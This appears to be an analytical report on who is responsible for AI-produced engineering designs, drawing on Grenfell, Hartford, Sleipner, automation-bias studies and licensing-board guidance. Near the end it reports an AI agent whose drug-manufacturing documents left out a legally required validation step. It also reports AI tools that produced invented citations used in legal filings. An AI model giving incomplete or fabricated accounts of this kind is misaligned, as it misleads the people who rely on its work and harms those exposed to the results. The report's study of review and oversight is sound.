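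These rules address several of the mistakes at Grenfell. Studio E had no experience of cladding a high-rise building and thought it could learn what it needed during the project. A firm in that position today should refuse the work or bring in the expertise first. A principal designer who leaves before the project ends must also give the client a written account of their compliance arrangements. At Grenfell, that would have been a good opportunity to notice that the fire strategy was unfinished.

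But a principal designer can coordinate the design properly without being able to judge how a wall will burn, so the role works only if they recognise when they need a fire engineer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry evidently wanted more than the new roles provided. Almost a year after the roles took effect, it recommended mandatory fire safety strategies for higher-risk buildings, a regulated profession of fire engineers and a licensing scheme for contractors. The government accepted the recommendations in February 2025, some of them only in principle.

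During 2025 developers complained that the Building Safety Regulator, which must approve high-rise designs before construction, was taking many months to decide. The regulator replied that many applications did not show how the design met the regulations. If so, some principal designers were failing at the central part of their job. Developers answered that the regulator had not explained clearly what it wanted. Both complaints may be fair, and the principal designers' work cannot be judged from the delays alone. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety authority, into a separate body, as a step towards the single construction regulator that the panel had recommended.

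The title "principal designer" also causes confusion because a separate set of construction safety rules uses it for a different job, which is dealing with risks to people's health and safety during building, maintenance and use. The client can give both jobs to one firm or split them between two. There is a case for keeping the jobs separate, since they call for different knowledge, but the shared title makes it easier for each firm to think the other is checking the fire rules.

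### Four firms and one AI pipeline

Suppose a 30-metre block of flats in England needs new cladding. A vendor sells an AI design pipeline, and a second firm configures it by loading the regulations and a library of products. An engineer at a third firm prompts the pipeline to design the wall. A consultant, who is also the principal designer, receives the drawings and a report marked "complies".

The law treats only people and firms as designers, not software. A designer is someone who, in the course of business, prepares or modifies a design or instructs a person under their control to do so. The engineer who prompts the pipeline would almost certainly count, as would the consultant who adapts its output. The vendor's position is less clear. Under HSE guidance on the parallel safety rules, the maker of a standard product is not a designer, but the person who selects it is, as is a manufacturer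 who develops a purpose-made product for one project. By analogy, the vendor of a general tool is probably not a designer, but a firm that configures the tool for this particular building may be.

That firm might reply that it only loaded published rules. Exova generally took a similar view of its fire strategies, arguing that it was applying public regulations and guidance rather than creating anything original. The Inquiry disagreed and held that Exova was a designer under the safety rules of the time.

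The four firms could easily repeat the assumptions made at Grenfell. The vendor expects its users to check the output. The configuring firm expects the engineer to notice if a rule doesn't suit the building. The engineer assumes the tool's rules are complete, and the consultant assumes the engineer would not have sent a wall design that fails those rules.

A pipeline's compliance report needs careful reading, because the word "complies" could mislead its readers in the same way as the product certificate for the Grenfell panels. The certificate's first page suggested that the panels had a good fire rating. Later pages limited that rating to particular colours and finishes, and stated that the certificate alone was not enough to work out the fire performance of a complete wall. Studio E's project architect did not read the certificate in full, and nobody at Harley gave it more than a cursory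 look during the project.

A good pipeline could still have prevented some of the errors at Grenfell. A simple rule about insulation above 18 metres would have flagged the specified product as soon as someone entered it. The current rules are even easier for software to check. Since 2018, England has banned most combustible materials from the external walls of blocks of flats of that height, so a program can look up each product's fire class and reject the ones that fail. It is much harder to judge whether the cavity barriers are in the right places around every window and will stay there in a fire, or whether the components that the ban exempts affect fire safety in combination.

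### A responsibility matrix for the wall

For this project, the contracts might produce the following matrix for the fire performance of the external wall:

| Task | Who does it | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| State which fire rules the software covers and which it omits | Vendor | Configuring firm, on the intended use |
| Load the rules and product data for this building | Configuring firm | Vendor and consultant |
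| Choose the panels, insulation and cavity barriers | Prompting engineer | Configuring firm |
| Decide how to show that the wall complies | Consultant | Prompting engineer |
| Judge the fire performance of the complete wall | **Empty** | All four firms |
| Repeat that judgement after a change of product | Whoever accepts the task above | Prompting engineer and contractor |

The empty cell represents the analysis that Exova promised and never delivered. None of the four firms would normally do this analysis. The vendor has never seen the building, and the configuring firm knows the product library but perhaps not the drawings. The engineer was engaged to produce a design. The consultant may have no training in fire engineering, and may not realise that the task exists when a "complies" report is attached to the drawings.

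The principal designer is responsible for noticing the empty cell and getting somebody to fill it. In most cases that should be a fire engineer with experience of similar walls, whose written appointment covers the complete wall and lasts until the work is finished. The engineer also needs the full drawings, the list of rules the software applied, and the authority to reject the design. If the client will not pay for this, the principal designer should refuse to present the wall as compliant. Principal designers could complete the matrix by entering their own names, but this would help only if they were competent to make the judgement.

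The last row matters because products change late in a project. In 2015 Harley ran short of the approved insulation at Grenfell and installed some from another manufacturer without telling Rydon or Studio E. An AI pipeline could make a similar substitution in seconds and issue new drawings still marked "complies". The fire engineer's earlier judgement would then apply to a different wall from the one being built.

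## Reviewing a design that the reviewer did not make

Whoever judges the fire performance of that cladding will be reviewing a design made by someone else or by software. Engineers do the same every day when a senior colleague checks calculations and drawings before the firm issues them. This in-house review is usually the first chance to catch an error, and on projects without an outside checker, it may be the only thorough review.

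### What a competent review contains

*What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a modest failure that shows what a reviewer should look for. CROSS is the confidential scheme through which British engineers report safety problems. On a house project, the upper walls did not line up with the walls below, so a concrete slab had to carry them. To save time, somebody modelled the masonry walls as slim concrete ones. The software treated these as stiff beams, so the calculated sag and reinforcement were both too low. The builder put in less than half the steel the slab needed, and the slab cracked. Nobody had checked the modelling concept, done a basic hand calculation or reviewed the model independently, and no experienced engineer had overseen the final drawings.

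The reviewer checks the modelling concept first because every later number depends on it. This means asking which parts of the model carry load, what holds each part in place and how the joints behave, then comparing the answers with the drawings. For the slab, the question was whether a masonry wall can act as a concrete beam, which an engineer can answer without opening the software.

The reviewer next calculates by hand the forces in a few members along the governing load path, the route by which the most dangerous load reaches the ground. The spans and loads for this have to come from the drawings and the brief, because a calculation that takes its inputs from the model will reproduce the model's mistakes.

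A rough comparison takes even less time. Suppose a building has four floors of 600 square metres, each carrying 8 kilonewtons per square metre. The columns must carry 4 × 600 × 8 = 19,200 kilonewtons to the foundations. If the forces at the bottom of the model add up to 14,400 kilonewtons, the model is probably missing a floor.

The last and hardest part is searching for what is missing. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) mentions an eight-storey building whose drawings came from a digital model and were missing several columns. Nobody noticed before construction.

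Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong numbers, which are on the page and can be checked. A drawing with a missing column can still look complete, and the calculations will match it if the structural model omits the column too. Reading the documents from front to back doesn't help much, because it only covers what is there. Reviewers need their own list of the loads, supports and failure modes they expect, preferably written before they open the report.

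The CROSS reports suggest that this matters more as design becomes more digital. Besides calculation errors, the 43 per cent of reports that Lockhart linked to digital processes appears to include errors in building information models and other modelling (13 per cent of all reports) and incorrect use of monitoring methods (8 per cent). Engineers choose what to report, so these figures show the mix of problems they notice, not how often digital work fails.

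Running the same program again is a poor check because the program can be wrong. The Structural Engineer's *CROSS Safety Report* (2026) describes a steel section with incorrect properties in an analysis program's database. In another case that ICE lists, a building control officer spotted a recurring calculation error caused by a flaw in the design software. The designers had submitted the work without noticing the error.

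### Hartford: a brace that worked in one direction

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow at 4.19 am on 18 January 1978, falling 25 metres to the arena floor. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there about six hours earlier, but the building was empty when the roof fell and nobody was hurt.

The Hartford stadium roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, that measured 91 by 110 metres and stood on four legs. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, the designers persuaded the city to buy a state-of-the-art analysis package by promising to save half a million dollars in construction.

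The bars in the top layer were in compression, and a slender bar in compression fails by buckling, or bowing sideways. The load at which this happens is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between the points that hold the bar straight. The bars were 9.14 metres long. The designers assumed that diagonal braces held each one at its midpoint, which made L 4.57 metres. But the braces at the edges of the roof lay in the same inclined plane as the bar. They could stop it bowing within that plane, but it was free to bow out of it, over its full length. Doubling L divides P by four, so this mistake alone removed 75 per cent of the capacity, as Martin (1999), in *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse*, points out. Joints that were more flexible than the designers had assumed made matters worse. On two sides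 of the roof, the force that the outer bars could safely take fell from about 710 kilonewtons in the original design to 69 as built.

*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) gives the resulting overloads as 852 per cent for the worst bars, and 213 and 72 per cent for two other groups. These percentages appear to compare what the original design allowed with what the finished joints could safely carry, so they include a safety margin and are based on the full design load. The roof never had to carry that much, which would explain how it stood for five years. Even on the night it fell, it carried 3.2 to 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about half of the 6.7 it should have been able to withstand.

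A reviewer could have caught this with one drawing and one line of arithmetic, by looking at an outer joint, asking in which directions the brace can hold the bar, and recalculating P with a length of 9.14 metres. A hand calculation using 4.57 metres would have wrongly confirmed the design. The computer analysis could not have revealed the problem, because its model left out the intermediate braces and applied the roof loads only at the main joints.

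The designers had a second chance during construction. The inspection agency warned them of excessive sag while the frame was still on the ground. Once the frame was in position, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted, and the designers replied that such differences were to be expected. A rough calculation would have shown that the difference needed more attention. In an elastic frame, sag grows in proportion to load. The frame weighed about 28 per cent more than the designers had estimated, which could explain about 28 per cent more sag than predicted, but not 100 per cent. Later, the subcontractor fitting the outer panels found that the supports did not line up with the distorted frame. The project manager told the subcontractor to deal with the problem or take responsibility for the delay.

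Investigators disagreed about the cause. Lev Zetlin Associates, whom the city's panel hired, blamed sideways buckling of the top bars, while a second firm thought the bars twisted first. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the designers disputed the Zetlin report. But the first two investigations both found gross design errors, and anyone who asked how the braces worked should have discovered the risk of either kind of buckling. The city had also waived the outside peer review it usually required for projects of this size.

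Brady suggests that the designers could hardly doubt the software's results after insisting that they needed to buy it. This is a plausible guess about their motives. A firm that has just paid for an AI design pipeline may be in a similar position.

### Sleipner A: half the water pressure on a wall

On 23 August 1991, the builder Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger to attach the deck. A wall cracked under about 65 metres of water. The 22 people on board escaped, and the structure sank in 18 minutes. The total loss was about $700 million. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that the wall was required to withstand 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed at less than 105 metres.

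The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The gaps between the cells formed small triangular shafts called tricells, which were open to the sea at the top and filled with water. The water pushed outwards on the tricell walls and produced shear, a force that tends to slice through a wall near its supports.

The designers had calculated this force by finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces, called elements, and approximates the forces in each. The answer can be badly wrong if the elements are too few or too distorted. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, describes how this happened. The team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness and filled in the sharp corners with concrete to shorten them. Colleagues considered this a smart solution. It also reduced the number of elements across each wall from six to four, but nobody thought this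 would affect the accuracy. The analysis underestimated the shear force by 43 per cent according to Wackers, and by 47 per cent according to an extract from the research institute SINTEF's investigation.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from an association for engineering simulation, puts the error at some 45 per cent and sets out the simple check. A wall under even pressure passes half the total load to each end:

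V = pL / 2

Here V is the shear per metre of the wall's height, p is the water pressure and L is the span. NAFEMS's simplified wall has a span of 5 metres. At a depth of 70 metres the pressure is about 700 kilonewtons per square metre, so V = 700 × 5 / 2 = 1,750 kilonewtons. An analysis that was 45 per cent too low would have given about 960 kilonewtons, but the designers apparently never compared the two figures.

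The check would have exposed the error in the shear force, but perhaps not the weakness of the wall. The design rules of the time also overestimated the wall's strength, giving a failure depth of 120 metres when 105 was required. An engineer who corrected the shear and then applied those rules might still have passed the wall. But a discrepancy this large would have given the team a good reason to look closely at the ends of the walls, where a small change would have helped. Collins and colleagues calculate that the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the steel ties through its thickness had continued higher up, or if certain bars had been half a metre longer. That would have been enough to survive the operation, though not to provide the full safety factor.

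The team's programs checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and listed the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. Because the programs underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, they left those locations off the list, so an engineer could have checked every listed location correctly without finding the error.

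The missing steel was also hard to see. To reduce the number of drawings, the engineers drew every type of bar in the tricell and listed separately how many belonged at each level, with a zero meaning no bar. On site, the steel was so dense that workers struggled to fit it in, and a gap did not stand out.

A professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake, but Wackers argues that there was no error until the investigators constructed one afterwards. An outside verifier had raised concerns about long, narrow elements in the model. Consultants then checked the irregular elements one by one and kept the tricell elements, which were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. The team's handbook allowed skews of up to 45 degrees, and an earlier platform had used similar shapes in the domes of its cells.

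Wackers argues convincingly that each step looked reasonable and that no rule forbade it. But these reviewers asked whether the elements were acceptable, when they could have used statics, without any hindsight, to check whether the force was right. Hindsight does help in picking out this wall from several thousand locations, so a reviewer should trace the main loads through the structure independently instead of starting from the software's list.

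Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement using slide-rule methods from 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and the builder had completed most of the structure.

### Experiments on people who check automated output

Psychologists call part of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the classic distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The tricell walls fit the description of an error of omission. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, cites a 1992 finding by Lee and Moray that people who trust automation more than their own judgement tend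 to go along with it.

Newer experiments confirm that the tendency persists with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort is worrying for engineering, because a reviewer who would have to rerun a pipeline and reissue 200 drawings to correct one beam has a strong incentive to decide that the beam is good enough.

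*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, received an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias. The rate was 9.0 per cent in one group (143 cases) and 3.9 per cent in the other (20 cases), so it may depend considerably on who does the checking. Both rates are low, but the experiment did not measure how often people miss something the AI left out, which is the bigger danger in a structural review.

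The pathology study uses a similarly strict definition, counting only cases in which wrong AI output changed a person's initially correct judgement. This separates the machine's influence from ordinary mistakes. But it requires a first judgement, which an engineer who opens a finished set of drawings often hasn't made. According to the study's review of earlier work, people may rely on automation more when its output is complicated to verify, and the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

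None of these participants reviewed a structure. Engineers have training, a licence they could lose, and the laws of statics to check against, which should all help. But the designers at Hartford were also professionals, and a calculation report is much harder to verify than a label on an image.

### When drawings arrive faster than anyone can read them

Programmers have had to review large amounts of AI-written work sooner than engineers. In a code review, one programmer reads another's changes before they go into the product. The practice was once slow and formal. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that Michael Fagan's structured inspections in the 1970s caught up to 80 per cent of errors before testing. Reviewers prepared in advance and used checklists, and work did not proceed until someone had verified the corrections.

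AI assistants now speed up individual coding tasks by more than half, but according to research that Kamalı and colleagues cite, AI-written contributions need more rounds of review than human ones. Reviewers who are given an AI assistant report more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. A structural reviewer with a similar assistant might write many comments about a drawing's notes and dimensions and still miss the unbraced bar.

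*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who typically spent about three hours a week on review. Of these, 47 per cent expected to spend more time on it over the next five years, and 23 per cent expected to spend less. Several expected AI to produce far more code for them to read, and one worried that an AI reviewer would miss a mistake because AI had made it. These are forecasts from a survey that began in December 2024, when the tools were much weaker. More recently, *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026), which presents guidelines drawn up with the help of 1,118 developers, describes reviewers as already receiving more AI-written code than they can absorb, from authors who may not fully understand it.

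The rates in these studies don't apply to engineering, but the pressure on reviewers probably does. Programmers can run code before release and often repair it afterwards. Nobody can load a finished building to failure to see whether the review worked, so an error the reviewer misses is more serious. But engineers can use equilibrium to check many forces independently, and most code has no equivalent check. Structural drawings are also repetitive, so one careful check may cover a detail that appears on 50 sheets.

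Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer has 200 hours to check a set of drawings with one serious error per 100 sheets. If an AI pipeline quadruples the number of sheets without changing the error rate or the hours, the reviewer finds a smaller share of the errors.

| | Conventional set | AI-produced set |
|---|---|---|
| Sheets | 400 | 1,600 |
| Review time per sheet | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
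| Serious errors in the set | 4 | 16 |
| Share the reviewer finds | 80% | 50% |
| Errors found | 3.2 | 8 |
| Errors left | 0.8 | 8 |

Ten times as many errors get through. The reviewer also finds more errors than before, 8 instead of 3.2, so a manager who counts review comments would conclude that the review had improved. At the lower detection rate, the number of undetected errors would fall back to 0.8 only if the pipeline made just one serious error per 1,000 sheets. Quadrupling the reviewer's hours would restore the 80 per cent detection rate, but 3.2 errors would still get through.

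Part of the increase reflects the larger amount of work. If the 1,600 sheets describe four buildings, each building has 2 remaining errors instead of 0.8, which is bad but not ten times worse. The fall from 80 to 50 per cent is an assumption, and no study here measures it for structural drawings. Errors from a pipeline may also be copies of one another. If a wrong default affects 12 sheets, a reviewer who traces it to its source can correct them all at once, but one who misses it leaves all 12 wrong.

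### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The measure with the best support is requiring a hand check before the reviewer sees the pipeline's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide for themselves first. In a structural review, the reviewer would write down the expected load path, the approximate forces in a few governing members and the list of load cases before opening the report. The Hartford, Sleipner and cracked slab cases also support this, although cases chosen because they failed cannot show how often hand checks succeed. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) called for better coordination between preliminary design and the full computer analysis, which would make the early hand calculations available for comparison.

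More explanation from the AI is a less reliable remedy. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A 300-page report that justifies every member might therefore reassure a reviewer without making the design easier to check. It would be more useful for the pipeline to print the total applied load beside the total reaction at the foundations, and the span and pressure beside each important shear force, so that anyone could check the arithmetic.

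A firm could measure its reviewers by seeding errors, which means planting known mistakes in a copy of the drawings and counting how many the reviewer finds. The firm must keep this copy from reaching the fabricator. If the reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and 4 real ones, the firm can estimate that there were 4 / 0.8 = 5 real errors and that one remains. This estimate is rough, because with only 10 planted errors the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so some of them should be omissions, such as a deleted column or load case. None of the studies above tested seeding on engineering drawings, but it would still be worth trying, because few firms can otherwise know whether their reviewers find 80 per cent of serious errors or 50.

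The argument for limiting volume is mainly arithmetic. Research on code review links reviewers' workload and the complexity of a change to review quality, but no experiment gives a safe number of sheets per day. A limit on sheets would also be easy to evade by putting more on each one. It would make more sense to count the distinct design decisions, such as connection types, load assumptions and changes of code edition, and to set the review hours from that count before the pipeline runs. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, argues that organisations routinely underestimate the time needed for validation and give polished AI output too little scrutiny. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field, but the warning applies to AI-generated drawing sets, which can look finished after a few minutes of computing.

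Bara also warns that reviewers may gradually lose the ability to find errors if AI does all the design work. The engineers who replaced Sleipner A could go back to hand methods because those methods were only 20 years old and some people still knew them. A firm that wants its reviewers to keep that ability will have to let them design something themselves occasionally, even when the pipeline could do it faster.

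## The engineer's seal and control over AI-produced work

The engineer of record seals the drawings after the firm has finished its own review. Clients, contractors and building officials can then rely on them without having watched the engineer work. Under the licensing statute at issue in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), engineers must seal the final documents that they prepare, or that others prepare under their "immediate personal supervision", and sealing makes them personally responsible for the contents.

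An engineer can accept responsibility for any document, even one they have never read, but stamping a drawing does not mean they supervised the work. AI doesn't change how engineers accept responsibility, but makes it much harder to tell whether they were in control of the work.

### What responsible charge requires

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, defines responsible charge strictly. Its position statement, revised in 2019, requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. "Reviewing drawings or documents after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" is not enough.

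NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on professional conduct, has been inconsistent about how much control an engineer needs over sealed work. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans without reviewing every one in detail, because he trusted the people he had hired. The board called this unethical. Many engineers objected that firms commonly worked this way, and in Case 90-6 the board relaxed its position. It allowed engineers to seal plans that others had prepared, or that came from computer-aided design software, if they directed the work and reviewed the plans "in some detail". The board explained that its code should not impose an impossible standard. Firms that find it impractical to review AI-generated drawings in detail could make the same argument.

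A later case shows that an engineer can know the drawings well without controlling the design. A public agency's engineers decided how to repair each section of its underground utility lines, and a consulting firm produced the drawings. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified and had reviewed every drawing, but had made none of the design decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines. NSPE concluded that sealing them would be unethical and that the agency's engineers should do it instead. An AI pipeline can leave an engineer in the same position, but with no other engineer who could seal the drawings instead.

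### Case 24-2: one engineer, two AI-assisted jobs

The board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant at a site and to design changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's reports had recently retired. Engineer A used AI for both jobs without telling the client and had never used the drafting software before.

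For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the prompts and received a first draft. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases, adjusted some wording and sealed the draft. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

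The board decided that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control. It still criticised Engineer A for leaving out technical citations and for entering confidential information without the client's consent. Because the software was open-source, the board treated entering the information as almost the same as publishing it. That might be fair for an online service that shares what users type, but a firm can run open-source software on its own computers without the data leaving the office.

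The board found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the plans without having kept responsible charge of the AI software and its output. It did not object to using AI for the plans.

These two verdicts are hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. The opinion quotes the rule that review after preparation is not enough, then accepts the report mainly because Engineer A reviewed it thoroughly after preparation. The board did not rely on the good reasons for treating the two jobs differently. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and had steered the report's draft through several prompts. A reader can also check a statement about a chemical against a journal, whereas a missing safety feature leaves nothing on the page to check. The board also inferred poor control of the plans partly from the errors in them. The same cursory review would have been just as poor if the software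 had happened to produce correct plans, though probably nobody would have complained.

The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, the board reasons that disclosure was warranted under the rule on giving credit for engineering work because AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents. Yet it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, and only asks engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Credit also seems the wrong reason for disclosure. Disclosure is useful because a client or checker who knows that software generated the layout can look for the kinds of error that software makes.

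Much of the reasoning comes from older cases. In Case 90-6, the board expected AI to follow computer-aided design and warned that engineers might use such software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". In Case 98-3, a mail advertisement promised that a CD-ROM would make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse. It read, "Never designed a highway before? No problem." An engineer bought the CD-ROM and began offering design services in a field where they had no experience, which the board called unethical.

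Case 98-3 established that software can't supply competence that the engineer lacks. Engineer A was competent, so Case 24-2 depended on whether Engineer A had control over the work. The 1990 opinion is less helpful on that question than it first appears, because engineers using the software of that time usually decided where the beams went and the program drew them. An AI pipeline may also choose the load cases, fill in the default values and discard the alternatives.

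The most practical part of the opinion compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints in advance, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. Before running the software, Engineer A could have listed the safety features that local regulations required, and afterward checked the plans against the list.

### What licensing boards require

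NSPE's opinions don't bind the state boards that license engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors was early to give advice, in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The board treats AI as one more software tool and considers the existing rules adequate. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is much more demanding in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025).

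The boards' national council, NCEES, adopted Position Statement 6.10 in 2025, which asks member boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026. Its covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes a national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses, but says that Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule.

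The most detailed of these documents is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, approved in May 2026.

| | Control during the work | Check on the result | Telling the client about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Board | Oversight, without further detail | Review for completeness, accuracy and accepted principles | Not mentioned |
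| North Carolina Board | Direct control, including all data inputs and work in progress | Engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | Not mentioned |
| NCEES statement, as circulated by the Idaho Board | Oversee and validate all critical processes | Independent checks before anyone uses the result | Not mentioned, though engineers should document methods and assumptions |
| PEGNL | Review, challenge and approve critical decisions | Independent verification, by traditional methods or professional judgement | Required where AI materially influences the work |

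All four make the engineer responsible for the result and require competence in the subject. All except Texas also expect engineers to understand what their AI tools can and can't do. They differ most on how much control the engineer must have before the AI finishes. An engineer in Texas could probably comply by reviewing a finished design very carefully. In North Carolina, the engineer must also have been able to change or reject the work while it was in progress.

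North Carolina widened its idea of control in May 2024. Until then, an engineer there could exercise responsible charge only over employees, as Eben explains in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*. A board applying that rule strictly might have had trouble with a design from another company's pipeline.

North Carolina's requirement that the engineer be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" is the strictest of these tests, but its meaning is uncertain. Taken literally, it could forbid designs that only an AI search would find. The AI Engineer, for example, refined its floating wind platform through 100 rounds of sizing, and a human engineer would be very unlikely to arrive at exactly the same tubes. But the test excludes only AI programs, so an engineer could take the finished platform, choose the load cases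 independently and run conventional solvers to confirm its strength and fatigue life. This would reproduce the evidence that the platform is safe without repeating the AI's search.

Requiring only the evidence would make more sense, because the finished platform has to withstand the sea however the designers arrived at it. For a standard beam connection, an engineer can satisfy either reading of the requirement in about an hour. The requirement also concerns what engineers are able to do, so they could meet it without ever redoing a calculation. The guidelines separately require engineers to review and validate AI output regularly, but let them decide how much to check.

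PEGNL covers the software itself in more detail. It says engineers should test a tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails, and oversee it more closely when they can't inspect its internal logic, as with most large language models. Its examples of inappropriate use include submitting unverified AI-generated drawings as final work. NSPE left open whether disclosure is required, but PEGNL makes it a duty. Engineers who ignore the guideline could face discipline.

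Other bodies are still working on the subject. CIBSE, the British body for building-services engineers, published its own position statement in November 2026, according to *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering* (Traviss, 2026). In the United States, NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for its August meeting, contains no motion titles that mention AI, although many titles give only a rule number.

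The council's committees were more worried about forged seals. Many state boards had reported a rise in alleged fraud, including by online brokers selling work under the seals of engineers who had never seen it or did not exist. One committee discussed replacing the stamp with digital authentication like that used in online banking. Such authentication would help prove who sealed a drawing, but not whether that person had controlled the design.

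### Discipline so far

There seems to be no published case of a board disciplining an engineer over AI-produced plans, but each board publishes its own orders, so an early case could easily go unnoticed. Boards do punish engineers who lend their seals. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes an engineer in the US Virgin Islands who allowed his seal to appear on land surveys he had no part in. The man who used the seal testified that a student had generated it by computer, misspelling the engineer's name, and that he kept it in the template he used for every survey. He also said that "everyone does it." A design pipeline that automatically adds a seal to each sheet would create the same problem on a larger scale.

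Lawyers have already faced discipline for relying on AI. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded a California attorney in August 2026 for filing a chart with invented citations to the patent's records. The attorney had used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, according to *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026), but the errors still reached the court. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026), an attorney received a six-month suspension after submitting a brief with AI-invented material and making false statements to a court about using AI.

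Engineers should expect similar treatment if they leave the checking to another program or lie about it. But anyone can catch a false citation by looking it up. A missing load case is much harder to find, so a board would have more trouble deciding whether a reasonable engineer should have noticed it.

A closer parallel to a missing load comes from drug manufacturing. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that it had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the law requires. The FDA recounts in its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), that the owner had not known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required".

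The FDA did not accept this explanation. It found that failing to review the AI-written documents was a violation, and required an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output if production resumed. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested its finished products for microbes. The warning letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

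The FDA's remedy is review after the fact, which does not amount to responsible charge. It would work only if the reviewer already knew what the documents should contain. North Carolina and Texas address this problem by telling engineers not to use AI on projects outside their established competence.

### Can an engineer adopt a design that already exists?

The best legal argument for sealing a finished AI design comes from a dispute over a warehouse and office building in Independence, Missouri. The architect had drawn plans for the builder but refused to seal them until the builder paid an extra $17,000. The builder instead hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, did the structural and stormwater calculations, revised the roof structure, moved a doorway and sealed every page.

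The licensing board suspended Bird's licence for three years, to be followed by a year's probation, because he had sealed work by an architect whom he had not supervised. Nobody claimed that the plans were substandard. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the decision in 2008. It noted that the statute requires an engineer to have "prepared" the documents, not drafted them. Engineers have always reused standard details and older drawings. In the court's view, Bird had prepared the plans because he had reviewed everything thoroughly and accepted responsibility for all of it, and nothing in the record suggested that he had failed to recalculate where necessary.

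The court contrasted Bird with the engineers in *Duncan*, the Hyatt Regency case, who were at fault because they had not reviewed drawings they were legally responsible for. Both decisions suggest that the key question is whether the engineer checked the work. On that reading, an engineer could adopt an AI design after a sufficiently thorough review.

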